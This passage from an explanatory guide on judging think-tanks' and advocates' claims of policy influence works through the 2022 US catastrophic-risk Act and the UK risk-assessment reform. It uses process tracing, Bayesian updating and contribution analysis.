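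Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. That shortage makes the fellows' influence more plausible, since a single expert matters more in an office with no others. It also means that offices might otherwise have taken fellows from similar programs, such as those run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

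In a 2016 dispute over the Iran nuclear deal, a government official described how advocates had been useful. Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, told the New York Times Magazine that the White House had created an "echo chamber" in favour of the deal. He named the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, as one of the outside groups it used. The Associated Press then reported that Ploughshares had given National Public Radio (NPR) $100,000 the year before to help it cover the deal and related issues. Critics saw the grant as an attempt to buy support, but NPR denied that the money had affected its coverage.

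According to Rhodes, though, much of the influence went from the White House to the advocates, who were repeating its arguments. Ploughshares may well have helped defend the deal in Congress, but that wouldn't mean it caused the administration to negotiate the deal. Rhodes also had a reason to exaggerate, since the story made him look very good at shaping public opinion.

### Three ways to measure influence

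In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür compared the main methods and argued for combining them. In reputation studies, researchers ask insiders which groups had influence. In preference attainment studies, they compare what each group wanted with what the government did. In process tracing, they follow one decision step by step and look for the evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true.

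Reputation is the easiest to measure, but it favours groups that are merely famous. Julia Coffman, who directs the Center for Evaluation Innovation, describes a partial remedy in *Innovation in evaluation part 3*. Researchers at the Brookings Institution asked policymakers and insiders to rate the groups that had tried to influence a school choice law in Louisiana, and included a group that didn't exist. They used its score as the zero point, so they could test whether a real group scored significantly better.

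Asking people to rate a fictitious institute alongside real ones corrects for those who give a polite rating to anything with a plausible name. It doesn't correct for fame, because a well-known group that did nothing would still outscore one that nobody had heard of. The catastrophic-risk field may also be too small for this method, since insiders might well notice the fictitious institute.

Preference attainment relies less on anyone's opinion, because submissions to a committee show what each group asked for. It works badly when many groups want the same thing. For example, the University of Oxford lists a recommendation to fund more PhD places in AI among the results of FHI's evidence to a House of Lords committee, but few British universities, if any, would have opposed that recommendation. The method can also overstate an organisation's influence if it asked for what the government already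 planned, or understate it if the organisation lost on most of a bill but stopped something worse.

Process tracing deals with these problems more directly, but it takes far more work and needs access to drafts and people. Coffman reports that Oxfam Great Britain, a charity, randomly picked about eight of its campaigns a year for an external evaluator to trace, so staff couldn't submit only the successes.

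The three methods could easily give different answers about the 2016 AI commission. A survey of the MPs might rank FHI highly, because they had questioned Cotton-Barratt in person. Under preference attainment, FHI, CSER, Future Advocacy and Nesta all got roughly what they wanted, with Nesta perhaps closest. Process tracing can't settle the question yet, because it would need evidence such as a dated draft showing whether the committee added the commission to its plans before or after the May hearing.

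### What the university panels accepted

The REF is a rare case in which outside panels graded claims of this kind. Universities described their impact in case studies of a few pages, and in 2021 impact counted for a quarter of each submission's overall result.

REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019) set sensible rules. Universities had to show an effect as distinct from publicity, so attendance at an event was not enough. Testimonials had to be mainly factual and make clear whether the witness had taken part in the work or was only reporting on it. The research had to have made a "distinct and material contribution", which is a lower bar than showing that the change would not have happened otherwise and allows several universities to claim the same result honestly.

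The checking was lighter than the rules suggest. Panels judged the case study itself, did not follow links for further evidence, and saw the supporting documents only in an audit. REF 2021 also advised people writing testimonials to discuss the researchers' contribution with the researchers first, then send them the statement. More usefully, it asked them to say whether the research was the main piece of evidence or one of many.

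Universities also had help in presenting their evidence. *Latest REF2021 intelligence* (2019), from the training firm Fast Track Impact, offered "one sneaky way" around the limit on sources. Researchers could interview their supporters, publish the quotes in a journal and cite the article as a single source.

Six of the twelve sources listed in CSER's case study are testimonials. An evaluator would want further evidence for several of the study's policy claims.

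| What CSER claimed | Evidence listed | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| It created the parliamentary group for future generations | Statement by the group's coordinator | A close partner agrees; CSER hosted the group's secretariat in its first year |
| Lord Bird's draft Future Generations Bill would not exist without it | Statement by Bird, the group's co-chair | The person leading the bill gives CSER credit |
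| It had "significant influence" on a European Commission paper about AI | Copy of the advice it sent | CSER gave advice |
| It inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk | Statement by a professor at Tampere University | An academic agrees |
| It put existential risk on the agenda of high-level meetings | Web pages about two events, among other sources | The events took place |

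Bird's statement is the strongest of these because he knew why he had started his campaign, but it concerns only a draft bill. The coordinator said just as firmly that the group "would not exist" without CSER's research, but had worked with CSER. The European claim is the weakest. To support it, CSER would need to show a passage that changed after the Commission read CSER's advice.

According to REF 2021's *Main Panel D overview report* (2022), at least one academic and one person from outside academia read each case study and scored it from zero to four stars in half-star steps. Watermeyer (2020, *SRHE Research Award Report*) interviewed people who had judged impact for the REF and found that their confidence grew partly from a sense of shared effort and good relations on the panel. But people who get along well and have read the same few pages can still make the same mistake.

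The REF published grades only for whole submissions. REF 2021's *Results and submissions* gives Cambridge's philosophers four stars for 66.7% of their impact. *Success in REF 2021*, from Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, says that this meant four of six case studies, but not which four. Oxford's philosophers received four stars for 43.8% of their impact, and 12.5% was unclassified. That 12.5% equals one of their eight case studies, which may or may not have been FHI's.

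The lowest grades are more informative. Nothing in Cambridge's impact profile fell below two stars, which the REF calls "considerable" impact, so both CSER and LCFI must have reached that level. The REF results for the previous round, in 2014, also show nothing below two stars for impact in Oxford philosophy, so FHI must have reached it too. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, the University of Oxford's case study on FHI that year, claimed "considerable impact on policy" and supported the claim mostly with advisory roles, lectures and interviews. Its only written testimony came from an education correspondent at BBC News.

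## Testing rival explanations with process tracing

Two people can agree about every document in a case and still disagree about what caused the policy, because the same documents often fit several explanations. Researchers use process tracing to choose between these explanations by looking for the evidence each should have left, much as a doctor uses a blood test to tell flu from malaria.

### Writing the explanations down first

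The evaluator starts by writing out the claim and its rivals, each as a chain of steps. Each step should name who told what to whom, when, and what that person did next, so "the parents raised awareness" is too vague. For the school crossing, in one chain the parents handed their petition to a councillor in March, she asked the road engineer for a price in April, and the council voted to fund the crossing in May. In a rival chain, the engineer counted injuries in January and put the crossing on next year's works list, and the council approved the whole list without discussing it.

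Before opening any files, the evaluator then lists the evidence each chain should have left. If the petition worked, there should be an email to the engineer dated after March. If the engineer had already decided, there should be a works list from before March with the crossing on it. Making these lists in advance is tedious, but an evaluator who reads the documents first can see almost any of them as support. After reading a councillor's friendly letter to the parents, for example, she will easily convince herself that she would have predicted it.

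Rival explanations can come from anyone involved, including officials and opponents, and from events that move policy regardless of what advocates do, such as elections and disasters. Omitting a good rival is a serious mistake because the evidence for it then ends up supporting the remaining explanations. Investigating some explanations more thoroughly than others also biases the result. An evaluator who interviews twenty of an advocate's contacts but spends one afternoon on the official's own plans will find more support for the advocate's influence, whatever happened.

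The search for evidence should go back to when the people involved first heard of the idea, which may be long before anyone introduced a bill. It can stop when the evaluator learns nothing new from more evidence of the same kind. If she finds an explanation that nobody had considered, she can add it to the list and test it against other evidence from the same case.

### Four kinds of test

Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. Political scientists sort them into four tests by what an evaluator learns from finding the trace and from not finding it. In this fictional example, the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the petition got the crossing built.

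| Test | Trace | Chance of finding it if the petition worked | Chance if it didn't | Her estimate if she finds it | Her estimate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A councillor praises the petition after the vote | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | Councillors received the petition before they voted | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | A councillor's email tells the engineer to add the crossing because of the petition | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
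| Doubly decisive | Minutes that must give the reason for every new crossing give the petition | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence only slightly strengthens or weakens an explanation. A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, though passing doesn't prove it. If the petition reached the council after the vote, the parents' claim that it changed the result is very unlikely to be true, but the council could also have ignored a petition that arrived early. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence means little. A councillor's email saying that the petition persuaded them would be hard to explain if the petition hadn't mattered, but councillors rarely write such candid emails even when a petition did persuade them. Doubly decisive evidence, which would confirm one explanation and rule out its rivals, is rare in politics because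 few governments have to record the real reasons for their decisions.

None of these tests gives certainty. Someone could have misdated the email, or the true explanation could be missing from the list. But the labels help in reading impact reports, which often present hoop tests as if they were smoking guns. For example, a report might say, "We briefed the minister two weeks before the announcement." The group's claim of influence would probably be false without some contact of this kind, but ministers hear from many people in that period.

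### Bayes' rule

The estimates in the table come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 3 to 7. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help to judge whether the claim is true.

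In another fictional example, an institute says it got a clause about vaccine stockpiles into a law. Before investigating, the evaluator gives this a 30% chance of being true. She then discovers that the clause contains an odd phrase from one of the institute's briefing papers. She thinks the probability of the phrase appearing is 0.8 if the institute got the clause in, and 0.2 if it didn't, since the drafters might have found it elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 3/7 to 12/7, a probability of about 63%.

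Next she looks for any contact between the institute and the drafters before the clause first appeared. She expects to find some with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The institute gives her access to its calendar and email, and she finds no contact. The probability of finding none is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds fall from 12/7 to 1.2/7, or a probability of 15%. The claim is now half as likely as it was before she started. The odd phrase is still in the law, but the institute and the drafters may both have taken it from the same book.

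The rule can also be used backwards to check someone else's confidence. To move from 30% to 90%, an evaluator needs evidence that is 21 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A thank-you letter alone is weaker evidence than that, so it doesn't justify 90% confidence.

Evidence can fit an explanation and still count against it. A law that dealt only with pandemics would be consistent with a campaign about every kind of catastrophe, but it would fit a reaction to Covid-19 better, so finding it should lower her estimate that the campaign was responsible. She therefore has to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false as carefully as how likely it would be if the claim were true. The probability if the claim is false is harder to estimate because it covers all the rival explanations, and she has to average over them, weighting each by its plausibility.

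Multiplying likelihood ratios is a mistake when the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose two newspapers report that the institute was behind the clause, and each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying them gives 16, which would take the evaluator from 30% to 87%. But if the second reporter copied the first, the second article would have appeared whether or not the story was true. Its likelihood ratio is then about 1, and she should stay at 63%, her estimate after the first report. For each new item, she should ask how probable it is given everything she has already found. Weak evidence from separate sources can still add up. Five independent items with a ratio of 1.5 each would take her from 30% to 76%.

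### Who was behind the 2022 Act

The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) that it had "contributed to the shaping of" the US catastrophic-risk bill. It described two features of the bill, an interagency committee and a review of plans for keeping the government running, but Congress removed both before passing the law. The claim may be true of the bill, but it doesn't show that the institute influenced what Congress enacted.

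A more ambitious claim is that advocates got the Act written and passed. This implies four steps: advocates took the idea to Senator Portman's or Senator Peters's office before June 2022, committee staff used it to write a bill, the advocates then found support in the House and in the press, and somebody persuaded the negotiators of the annual defence bill to include it. Each step should have left traces, and most of the public traces concern the third step.

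Jared Brown's fund did the lobbying while he also worked for the institute. The fund's name differs slightly between ProPublica's lobbying page and the CNAS biography, and a third version exists, so an evaluator has to check that all three refer to the same body. Siviq, a website with data on non-profits, has a 2023 tax return for the "Action Fund for Technology and Emerging Risk", which Brown signed as president. His signature connects the return to the CNAS biography.

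The lobbying page doesn't name a president, so the link there is less direct. But the fund's tax return describes a campaign called Project Global Shield, which had urged the US government to assess and reduce global catastrophic risk more thoroughly. The page and the return almost certainly refer to the same fund, because the names are almost the same and the lobbying had the same aim at the same time. The campaign's name also resembles that of Global Shield, the group that Open Philanthropy later funded, but the return doesn't mention a connection.

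Siviq's figures imply that the fund spent about $1,000 in 2021 and $200,000 in 2022. If the fund shaped the bill that Portman introduced on 23 June 2022, it probably did so in less than six months, or Brown had already done the work in his other job. The fund also received $626,000 in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. That grant apparently didn't pay for the campaign, because the fund's return lists $636,970 still held at the end of the year. The fund gave the money back in October 2023 and dissolved two months later.

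### The evidence for the advocates

The lobbying filings pass a hoop test, because the fund's campaign could hardly have influenced the bill if the fund had never contacted Congress about it. Representatives Michael McCaul and Dina Titus introduced the House version on 28 July 2022, but ProPublica's page gives no dates for the lobbying, so it doesn't show whether anyone was lobbying for the fund before June. The filings could look the same whether the fund wrote the bill or heard about it in the news.

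The lobbyists were well connected. According to ProPublica, Natalie Enclade had been on loan to the Senate homeland security committee and had run FEMA's work on individual and community preparedness. Ryan Berger had been deputy chief of staff to Senator Joni Ernst, who sat on the committee that writes the Senate's defence bill. Andy Keiser had been chief of staff to Representative Mike Rogers of Michigan.

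These careers are only straw-in-the-wind evidence of the campaign's influence. They fit the Act's history, since the bill called for more personal and local readiness, which was Enclade's subject, and passed inside a defence bill, which was Ernst's. But FEMA and the committee's own staff also knew about local readiness, and any serious campaign would have hired people with contacts like these, even one that failed. The careers are mainly useful for deciding whom to interview.

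Brown's career is more suggestive. He analyzed emergency management at the Congressional Research Service before advising GCRI and the institute. The bill combines ideas from both fields. Its definitions refer to human extinction, and its operative clauses refer to FEMA's planning documents. Few people in Washington knew both subjects well. But the committee oversees FEMA, so its staff needed to learn only about extinction risk.

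Brown's two jobs also mean the institute's claim and the fund's lobbying aren't independent evidence. The institute paid him $115,085, according to a tax filing on ProPublica, and the fund paid him $12,000 in 2023 for about five hours a week. CNAS describes him as advising on draft policy in both roles. When the institute wrote that it had helped shape the bill, it may well have been describing the same meetings that the fund paid for.

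In early August 2022, former members of Congress Brad Carson and Mike Rogers published an op-ed in Breaking Defense, a defence news website, urging Congress to pass the bill that year. They wrote that few items on the agenda deserved higher priority. Carson had also been an under secretary of the Army, and Rogers, who represented Michigan and was Keiser's old boss, had chaired the House intelligence committee. A different Mike Rogers, from Alabama, was then the top Republican on the House Armed Services Committee. An evaluator who confused the two would think that one of the defence bill's negotiators had publicly endorsed the measure.

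The op-ed doesn't mention the fund. Keiser may have asked Rogers, his former boss, to write it, which would show that the campaign was well organised, but Rogers could also have agreed with the bill for his own reasons. The op-ed came out more than a month after Portman introduced the bill, so it can't explain why he did. It is also weak evidence of influence over the final text, because Carson and Rogers called both the risk assessment and the review of plans for keeping the government running critical, and Congress kept only the assessment.

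They also quoted a passage on existential threats from *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 report by the US National Intelligence Council. Four months later, the US Senate committee's report on the bill drew on the same passage. Both could have got it from the same advocate's briefing paper, or the committee's staff could have taken it from the op-ed. But the passage is such an obvious choice that each could easily have found it independently.

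The bill's vocabulary is better evidence. Bliss notes that the Act defines existential risk by its potential to cause human extinction. He traces the concept to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it remained in academic work for most of the next two decades. A senator worried about hurricanes and terrorism wouldn't normally write it into a bill. Somebody brought the field's ideas to the drafters, but it need not have been Brown. The drafters could have got the ideas from the intelligence council or from the Global Challenges Foundation, which the committee also cited. Other groups were also making the case in public, including the Federation of American Scientists in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*.

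### The rivals

Covid-19 is the obvious rival explanation. After the committee approved the bill, Portman said that the pandemic had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*). This is weak evidence of his motive, because any senator promoting a preparedness bill in 2022 would have mentioned Covid, including one who had got the idea from a lobbyist.

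The pandemic is also an incomplete explanation, because by itself it would more naturally have led to a law about pandemics. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, Peters's office also listed supervolcanoes, solar flares and the abuse of AI. Covid probably made senators more willing to listen, but someone still had to suggest these other risks.

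The sponsors may have thought of them on their own. They led the committee responsible for homeland security, and Peters had recently introduced another bill, on detecting threats from weapons. Portman was about to retire, as a commenter pointed out under *Two US Senators have introduced a bipartisan bill specifically focused on catastrophic risk mitigation*, a forum post about the bill. A retiring senator can spend time on risks such as solar flares without worrying about re-election. If this explanation is right, Portman or Peters should have raised such risks before any advocate contacted them. An evaluator could look for evidence of this in years of their speeches and hearings.

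Neither press release mentions an advocate, but senators' press releases rarely do.

Committee staff certainly had a part in it. The U.S. Senate report lists eight of them, including a homeland security director for each party. It names no outside drafter, but committee reports seldom do. The staff's role is a rival explanation to the advocates' influence only if the staff came up with the idea themselves. If Brown gave them a draft and they improved it, both explanations are true.

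The catastrophic-risk measure became law as part of the defence bill. ProPublica's *S.4488* shows that the Senate bill had only three cosponsors. The House passed the defence bill, with the measure in it, five days before the committee sent its own version to the full Senate. Someone had therefore already arranged for the measure to be included, and an evaluator should look for whoever did so between August and early December. It may have been a lobbyist, but the committee's chair and senior Republican were well placed to ask for the measure to be included without any help.

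These explanations are mostly compatible. Congress was receptive after Covid, two powerful senators adopted the idea, staff and agencies wrote the text, and the text passed as part of the defence bill. Advocates could have started this process or joined it once it was under way.

### A rough estimate

The claim that outside advocates changed the bill's contents is the easiest to quantify. The probabilities below are rough guesses, and each takes into account the evidence in the rows above it.

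| Evidence | Probability if advocates changed the bill | Probability if they didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional campaign, with lobbyists and an op-ed | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The institute's claim that it contributed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| The field's vocabulary in the bill | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 |
| No mention of advocates by the sponsors | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The filings, the lobbyists and the op-ed share a row because they probably all came from one campaign. The four rows have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.8. Someone who initially thought it 20% likely that advocates influenced the bill should now think it 49% likely, and someone who started at 40% should end up at 72%. So it is reasonable to think advocates influenced the bill, but much of that confidence comes from what a person believed before seeing the evidence.

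One smoking gun would largely remove the disagreement. Suppose an evaluator found an email from Brown to committee staff, sent before June 2022, containing a clause that later appeared in the bill. The chance of finding such an email might be 0.3 if advocates changed the bill and 0.01 if they didn't, a ratio of 30. The person at 49% would move to 97%, and the person at 72% to 99%.

No such email is public, nor is the committee's first draft, any record of who met Portman's staff in spring 2022, or any account of how the measure got into the defence bill. Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The original lobbying reports should be dated, which would show whether the fund had hired lobbyists before the bill existed. The fund's 2022 tax return should include a description of that year's campaign. The eight staff members are on record by name, and at least some of them must know where the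 bill came from.

Brown could probably settle much of this from his own emails. An advocate who expects to claim credit later can save dated drafts while working and give copies to someone outside the organisation. This takes almost no effort and is far more convincing than a recollection written for an annual report. But an organisation that knows how it will be judged may start sending drafts to every office in Congress in the hope that something matches.

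### Whether the numbers help

Barbara Befani and colleagues tried the numerical method on a real claim of policy influence in *Clearing the Fog* (2016), a briefing from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a London research organisation. Drawing on the institute's work in Uganda, they argued that process tracing with Bayes' rule lets evaluators show how confident they are that a project contributed to a change, and lets others repeat the reasoning. They showed that an evaluator can apply the method to policy work, but it is much harder to establish whether the method gives the right answer, because nobody knows the true causes of a government's decision well enough to check the result against them.

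The political scientist Sherry Zaks is much more sceptical. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021), she examined several of its supporters' promises, including that the method deals fully with rival explanations and prevents confirmation bias. She found the method a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concluded that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects.

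The estimate for the 2022 Act supports this criticism. Its least certain number is the 0.45, the chance that the field's vocabulary would have appeared in the bill without any advocate's help. Someone who thinks the intelligence council had already made these terms familiar might put it at 0.8, while someone who finds them bizarre in a Senate bill might put it at 0.2. If the other numbers stayed the same, the final answer could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. An evaluator who wanted a particular result could get it by adjusting this one guess, and the arithmetic would make the result look more scientific than it was.

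The simple form of Bayes' rule also assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but Covid and a lobbyist can easily both have contributed. The evaluator can instead list the combinations: advocates alone, Covid alone, both and neither. She then needs evidence that would be likely if both had mattered and unlikely if only one had, which is hard to think of. The calculation also becomes very long with a dozen pieces of evidence, so it makes sense to use numbers only for the few that matter most.

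The best argument for using numbers is that they show where people disagree. Two evaluators who called the evidence for the Act "moderate" and "strong" could argue for hours. If they write down 0.8 and 0.2 for the vocabulary, they know to check how often earlier bills used the same terms when no advocate was involved. Evaluators can also make their guesses separately before comparing them, so that one confident colleague doesn't set everyone else's figures.

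This makes the numerical version promising, but no one has yet proved that evaluators who use it get the right answer more often. For most claimed wins, an evaluator will learn more from listing the rival explanations honestly and finding one dated draft than from refining her probabilities.

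## Building a contribution case: UK national risk assessment

Contribution analysis suits the reform of UK national risk assessment better than process tracing does. Process tracing works best when explanations compete, so that evidence for one counts against another, and the explanations for this reform mostly don't compete. In 2020 and 2021, the pandemic, several peers, some civil servants and a few small organisations all pushed the government in roughly the same direction. In contribution analysis, the evaluator builds and tests a case that an activity was one of the causes of an outcome.

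John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked with the federal auditor general, introduced the method in 1999. Performance reports often implied that a programme had produced the results listed in them, and he wanted a practical way to check. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, describe how evaluators later extended the method to complex programmes that they couldn't test with an experiment. It has six steps:

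1. Frame the causal question and decide how confident the answer needs to be.
2. Write out the theory of change, with its assumptions and the rival explanations.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists for each link.
4. Assemble the contribution story and look for its weak links.
5. Collect more evidence where the story is weak.
6. Revise the story, and go back to an earlier step if it still doesn't hold.

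BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, an online guide for evaluators, sets four conditions for a sound claim. The theory of change must make sense to a range of the people involved. The organisation must have done what it planned, and the expected chain of results must have followed. The evaluator must have assessed other influences and either ruled them out or acknowledged their part.

### A necessary part of a sufficient package

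Suppose the council will build the school crossing if it has a petition, a safety log and some spare money. These are sufficient together, although the petition alone would achieve nothing. The petition is a necessary part of this combination because the other two would not be enough without it. But the council would also build a crossing without a petition if a car hit a child outside the school.

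The petition is therefore a cause of the crossing, even though it wasn't enough by itself and wasn't the only way to get one. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed this relationship in *Causes and Conditions* (1965) as a looser alternative to the view that a cause must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Mayne adopted it for evaluation and, in the brief *Making causal claims*, called such a factor a "contributory cause".

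Contribution is harder to judge when two packages are complete at once. If the accident happens in the week that the parents hand in their petition, the council has two sufficient reasons to act. Philosophers disagree about whether the petition is a cause in such a case, but the parents would certainly say that it contributed. Covid-19 corresponds to the accident in the UK case.

### The question and the causal chain

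The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's internal comparison of the emergencies the UK might face, and the National Risk Register is the public version. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who ran the secretariat of the parliamentary group for future generations, thought the assessment's method hid the worst dangers. Officials had written in the 2017 register that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths.

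Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* explained the problem to the Lords committee on risk in February 2021. Officials scored deaths on a five-point scale, and the top score covered everything above 1,000. Each band was about five times the size of the one below, so if the scale had continued, Covid would have scored seven or eight. Officials left out risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. They also seemed to choose their "reasonable worst-case scenarios" based partly on what the government could reasonably prepare for, which could make a risk look smaller than it was.

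Contribution analysis can't show whether the group caused the reform, so the better question is whether it is reasonable to conclude that the group's work was one of the causes of the government's decision to review its method and of the changes that followed. How confident the answer needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A donor renewing a small grant can accept more doubt than one who wants to copy the group in ten other countries.

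Mayne's first step also includes checking whether the scale of the effort fits the claimed effect. According to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, the secretariat cost about £63,500 over thirteen months and spent an eighth of its time on its paper about risk management. An effort this small could plausibly have persuaded officials to review a method, since a review takes few resources and commits them to little, but it is much less plausible that it transformed British emergency planning.

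The group's published theory of change was a single line, in which research, a growing membership and campaigning led to policy changes through parliamentarians. An evaluator can't test that until she has written out who did what. In this case there were two routes:

- **Through the Lords.** Hilton helps Lord Rees to win a Lords inquiry, the inquiry criticises the system, and the government changes it in response.
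- **Through the Cabinet Office.** Hilton and Baylon's paper reaches officials, who agree to review the method. Ministers make the promise public, and officials then change the assessment.

The case for influence through the Cabinet Office fails if officials had decided on a review before they heard from the group. The main alternative explanations for the review are the officials' own plans, Covid and the work of other organisations.

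### The record from 2019 to 2022

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Officials shorten the risk assessment's horizon from five years to two. Hilton and Baylon hold most of their interviews with twelve current and former civil servants |
| 17 June 2020 | The Lords Liaison Committee, which recommends topics for special inquiries, shortlists Rees's proposal |
| 13 July 2020 | Rees makes his case to the Liaison Committee |
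| 29 July 2020 | The Liaison Committee recommends the inquiry to the House of Lords |
| 15 October 2020 | The Lords appoint the committee on risk |
| 12 November 2020 | Cambridge's CSER publishes Hilton and Baylon's paper |
| November 2020, day unknown | Cabinet Office staff tell the group about a review of the method |
| February 2021 | The group launches the paper in Parliament |
| 16 March 2021 | The government publicly promises to review its approach to risk assessment |
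| June 2021 | "Future Proof", a report on extreme risks, comes out. The government commissions research on risk assessment from the Royal Academy of Engineering |
| 3 December 2021 | The Lords committee reports |
| March 2022 | The government responds |

The March 2021 promise was part of the Integrated Review, which set out the government's policy on security, defence, development and foreign affairs. Most of the evidence that the group influenced it comes from the group's own impact report. In the November email, Cabinet Office staff committed to a "National Risk Assessment methodology review" and said the relevant team would be in touch. Thirty-two people from Parliament and the civil service came to the February launch, including two senior civil servants who worked on risk. Somebody had "apparently" sent the paper to John Bew, who led the Integrated Review. The Deputy National Security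 Adviser wrote to thank Hilton, saying his work had contributed to the review.

Some of the group's dates need checking. Hilton, who reviewed the group's record in 2025 under the name weeatquince, wrote that the Lords inquiry was confirmed in April 2020. But the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020) shows it was still one of three shortlisted proposals in mid-June. The recommendation reached the House on 29 July, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes debates. Hilton may have been thinking of an informal assurance, or may have misremembered.

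### The weak links

The evidence is strongest for the link between the group and the Lords inquiry. Hilton told the Lords committee in writing that he had worked for Rees on setting up the inquiry. Rees was a member of that committee and would have known if this was false. The APPG for Future Generations also reported in 2020 that 16 of its other members had supported the request. But Rees had co-founded CSER and had written about catastrophic risks for years, so he didn't need persuading. The group probably helped him most by preparing the case and finding supporters.

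The inquiry's effect is less clear. It can't explain the promise of March 2021, because the committee didn't report until that December. According to the Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the report identified weaknesses in the country's preparation for unlikely but very damaging events. The committee also called for a "whole of society approach to resilience", in a passage that Airmic, a British association of risk managers, later quoted. But Resilience First (2021), a business network, had already found the same idea among the government's priorities in March. Hilton counts the government's positive response to many of the committee's suggestions as a success. That response is weaker evidence of the inquiry's influence if some of the suggestions were already government policy.

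The November email is the biggest difficulty for the Cabinet Office route. It came about three months before the launch in Parliament, so the launch can't have prompted it. The paper's publication might have, since CSER's *Risk management in the UK* (2020) is dated 12 November. If the email came before that date, though, officials weren't responding to the published paper, and if it came later, they had at most 18 days to read the paper and decide to review part of the country's national security planning. They had probably been considering a review already.

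Officials could have come across the group's ideas earlier, because Hilton and Baylon had sent a previous version of the paper to a parliamentary committee. But the group itself wrote that its easy success might mean its suggestions were in line with the government's internal plans.

### Evidence from outside the group

Parliament's records make those doubts more serious. On 13 July 2020, four months before the paper came out, Earl Howe told Rees that the Integrated Review "will look at the risk assessment process". As the government's deputy leader in the Lords, Howe was well placed to know. His remark is in the transcript published as the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020).

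The group may still have contributed. By June 2020 it was campaigning on risk management with help from Alpenglow, which later became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). Either could have reached the officials planning the Integrated Review before Howe spoke, but no public evidence shows that either did.

Covid had also made some kind of reform likely. The Prime Minister's foreword to the Integrated Review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), said Covid had "reminded us" that national resilience can be tested in many ways. Rees opened his pitch by calling the pandemic a wake-up call. Risk managers with no obvious connection to the group agreed. Airmic wrote that Covid had shown the system to be "inflexible and deficient", and the *White paper on risk assessment and risk planning* from ISRM, an institute for risk managers, described the existing frameworks as completely unfit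 for purpose.

Covid explains why the government reviewed its method better than it explains the changes the government made, such as the longer horizon. According to ISRM, officials had already rated emerging infectious diseases four out of five for likelihood over the next five years in the 2017 register. They therefore expected a new disease but badly underestimated how large the outbreak would be, and looking further ahead would not have fixed that. Someone who had studied the method closely must have suggested a longer horizon separately.

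That could have been Hilton and Baylon, but they weren't the first to notice the problem. Hilton's evidence to the Lords cites a 2019 report by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which advises MPs and peers, for both the cut from five years to two and the concern that short horizons work badly for floods and wildfires. The officials who made the cut also knew about it. When the government returned some risks to five years, it was partly undoing its own recent decision.

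Some of the group's other ideas had also been around for years. A 2012 review for the Government Office for Science had looked at unlikely, high-impact risks, and Hilton urged the government to adopt some of its recommendations on showing uncertainty. Officials could therefore have found these ideas without the group, but they had left some of them unused for eight years, so getting them adopted would still be an achievement.

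### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR is harder to classify, because it was both the group's ally and another possible explanation for the reform. The group acknowledged CLTR's support before the March 2021 promise. Hilton then contributed to "Future Proof", and CLTR based much of its campaigning on the ideas in it. "Future Proof" came out in June 2021, so it can't have caused the promise, but it could have affected what officials did next.

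The group thought it saw signs of this in July 2021, when the Cabinet Office minister Penny Mordaunt launched a call for evidence on national resilience. The group thought her speech borrowed central themes from "Future Proof", but described its own role as unclear because it had no evidence that its work was the source.

CLTR probably mattered more after 2021, because the group had largely turned to other work. Early that year, Hilton cut his hours to about one day a week. The group worked on a bill on future generations and later on Ukraine, then lost its secretariat and was off Parliament's register from March 2024 until November 2025. In his 2025 review, Hilton wrote that other organisations had done the follow-up work, and named CLTR among those that had pressed the government to adopt the recommendations.

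There is little public evidence of what CLTR achieved. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* praises CLTR's direct advice to senior officials and "research that translates into actionable government strategies", but doesn't name a strategy. CLTR may have had more influence than the group but left less of a public record. An evaluator would need to know which officials it advised, when, and what they changed afterwards.

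### The evidence still missing

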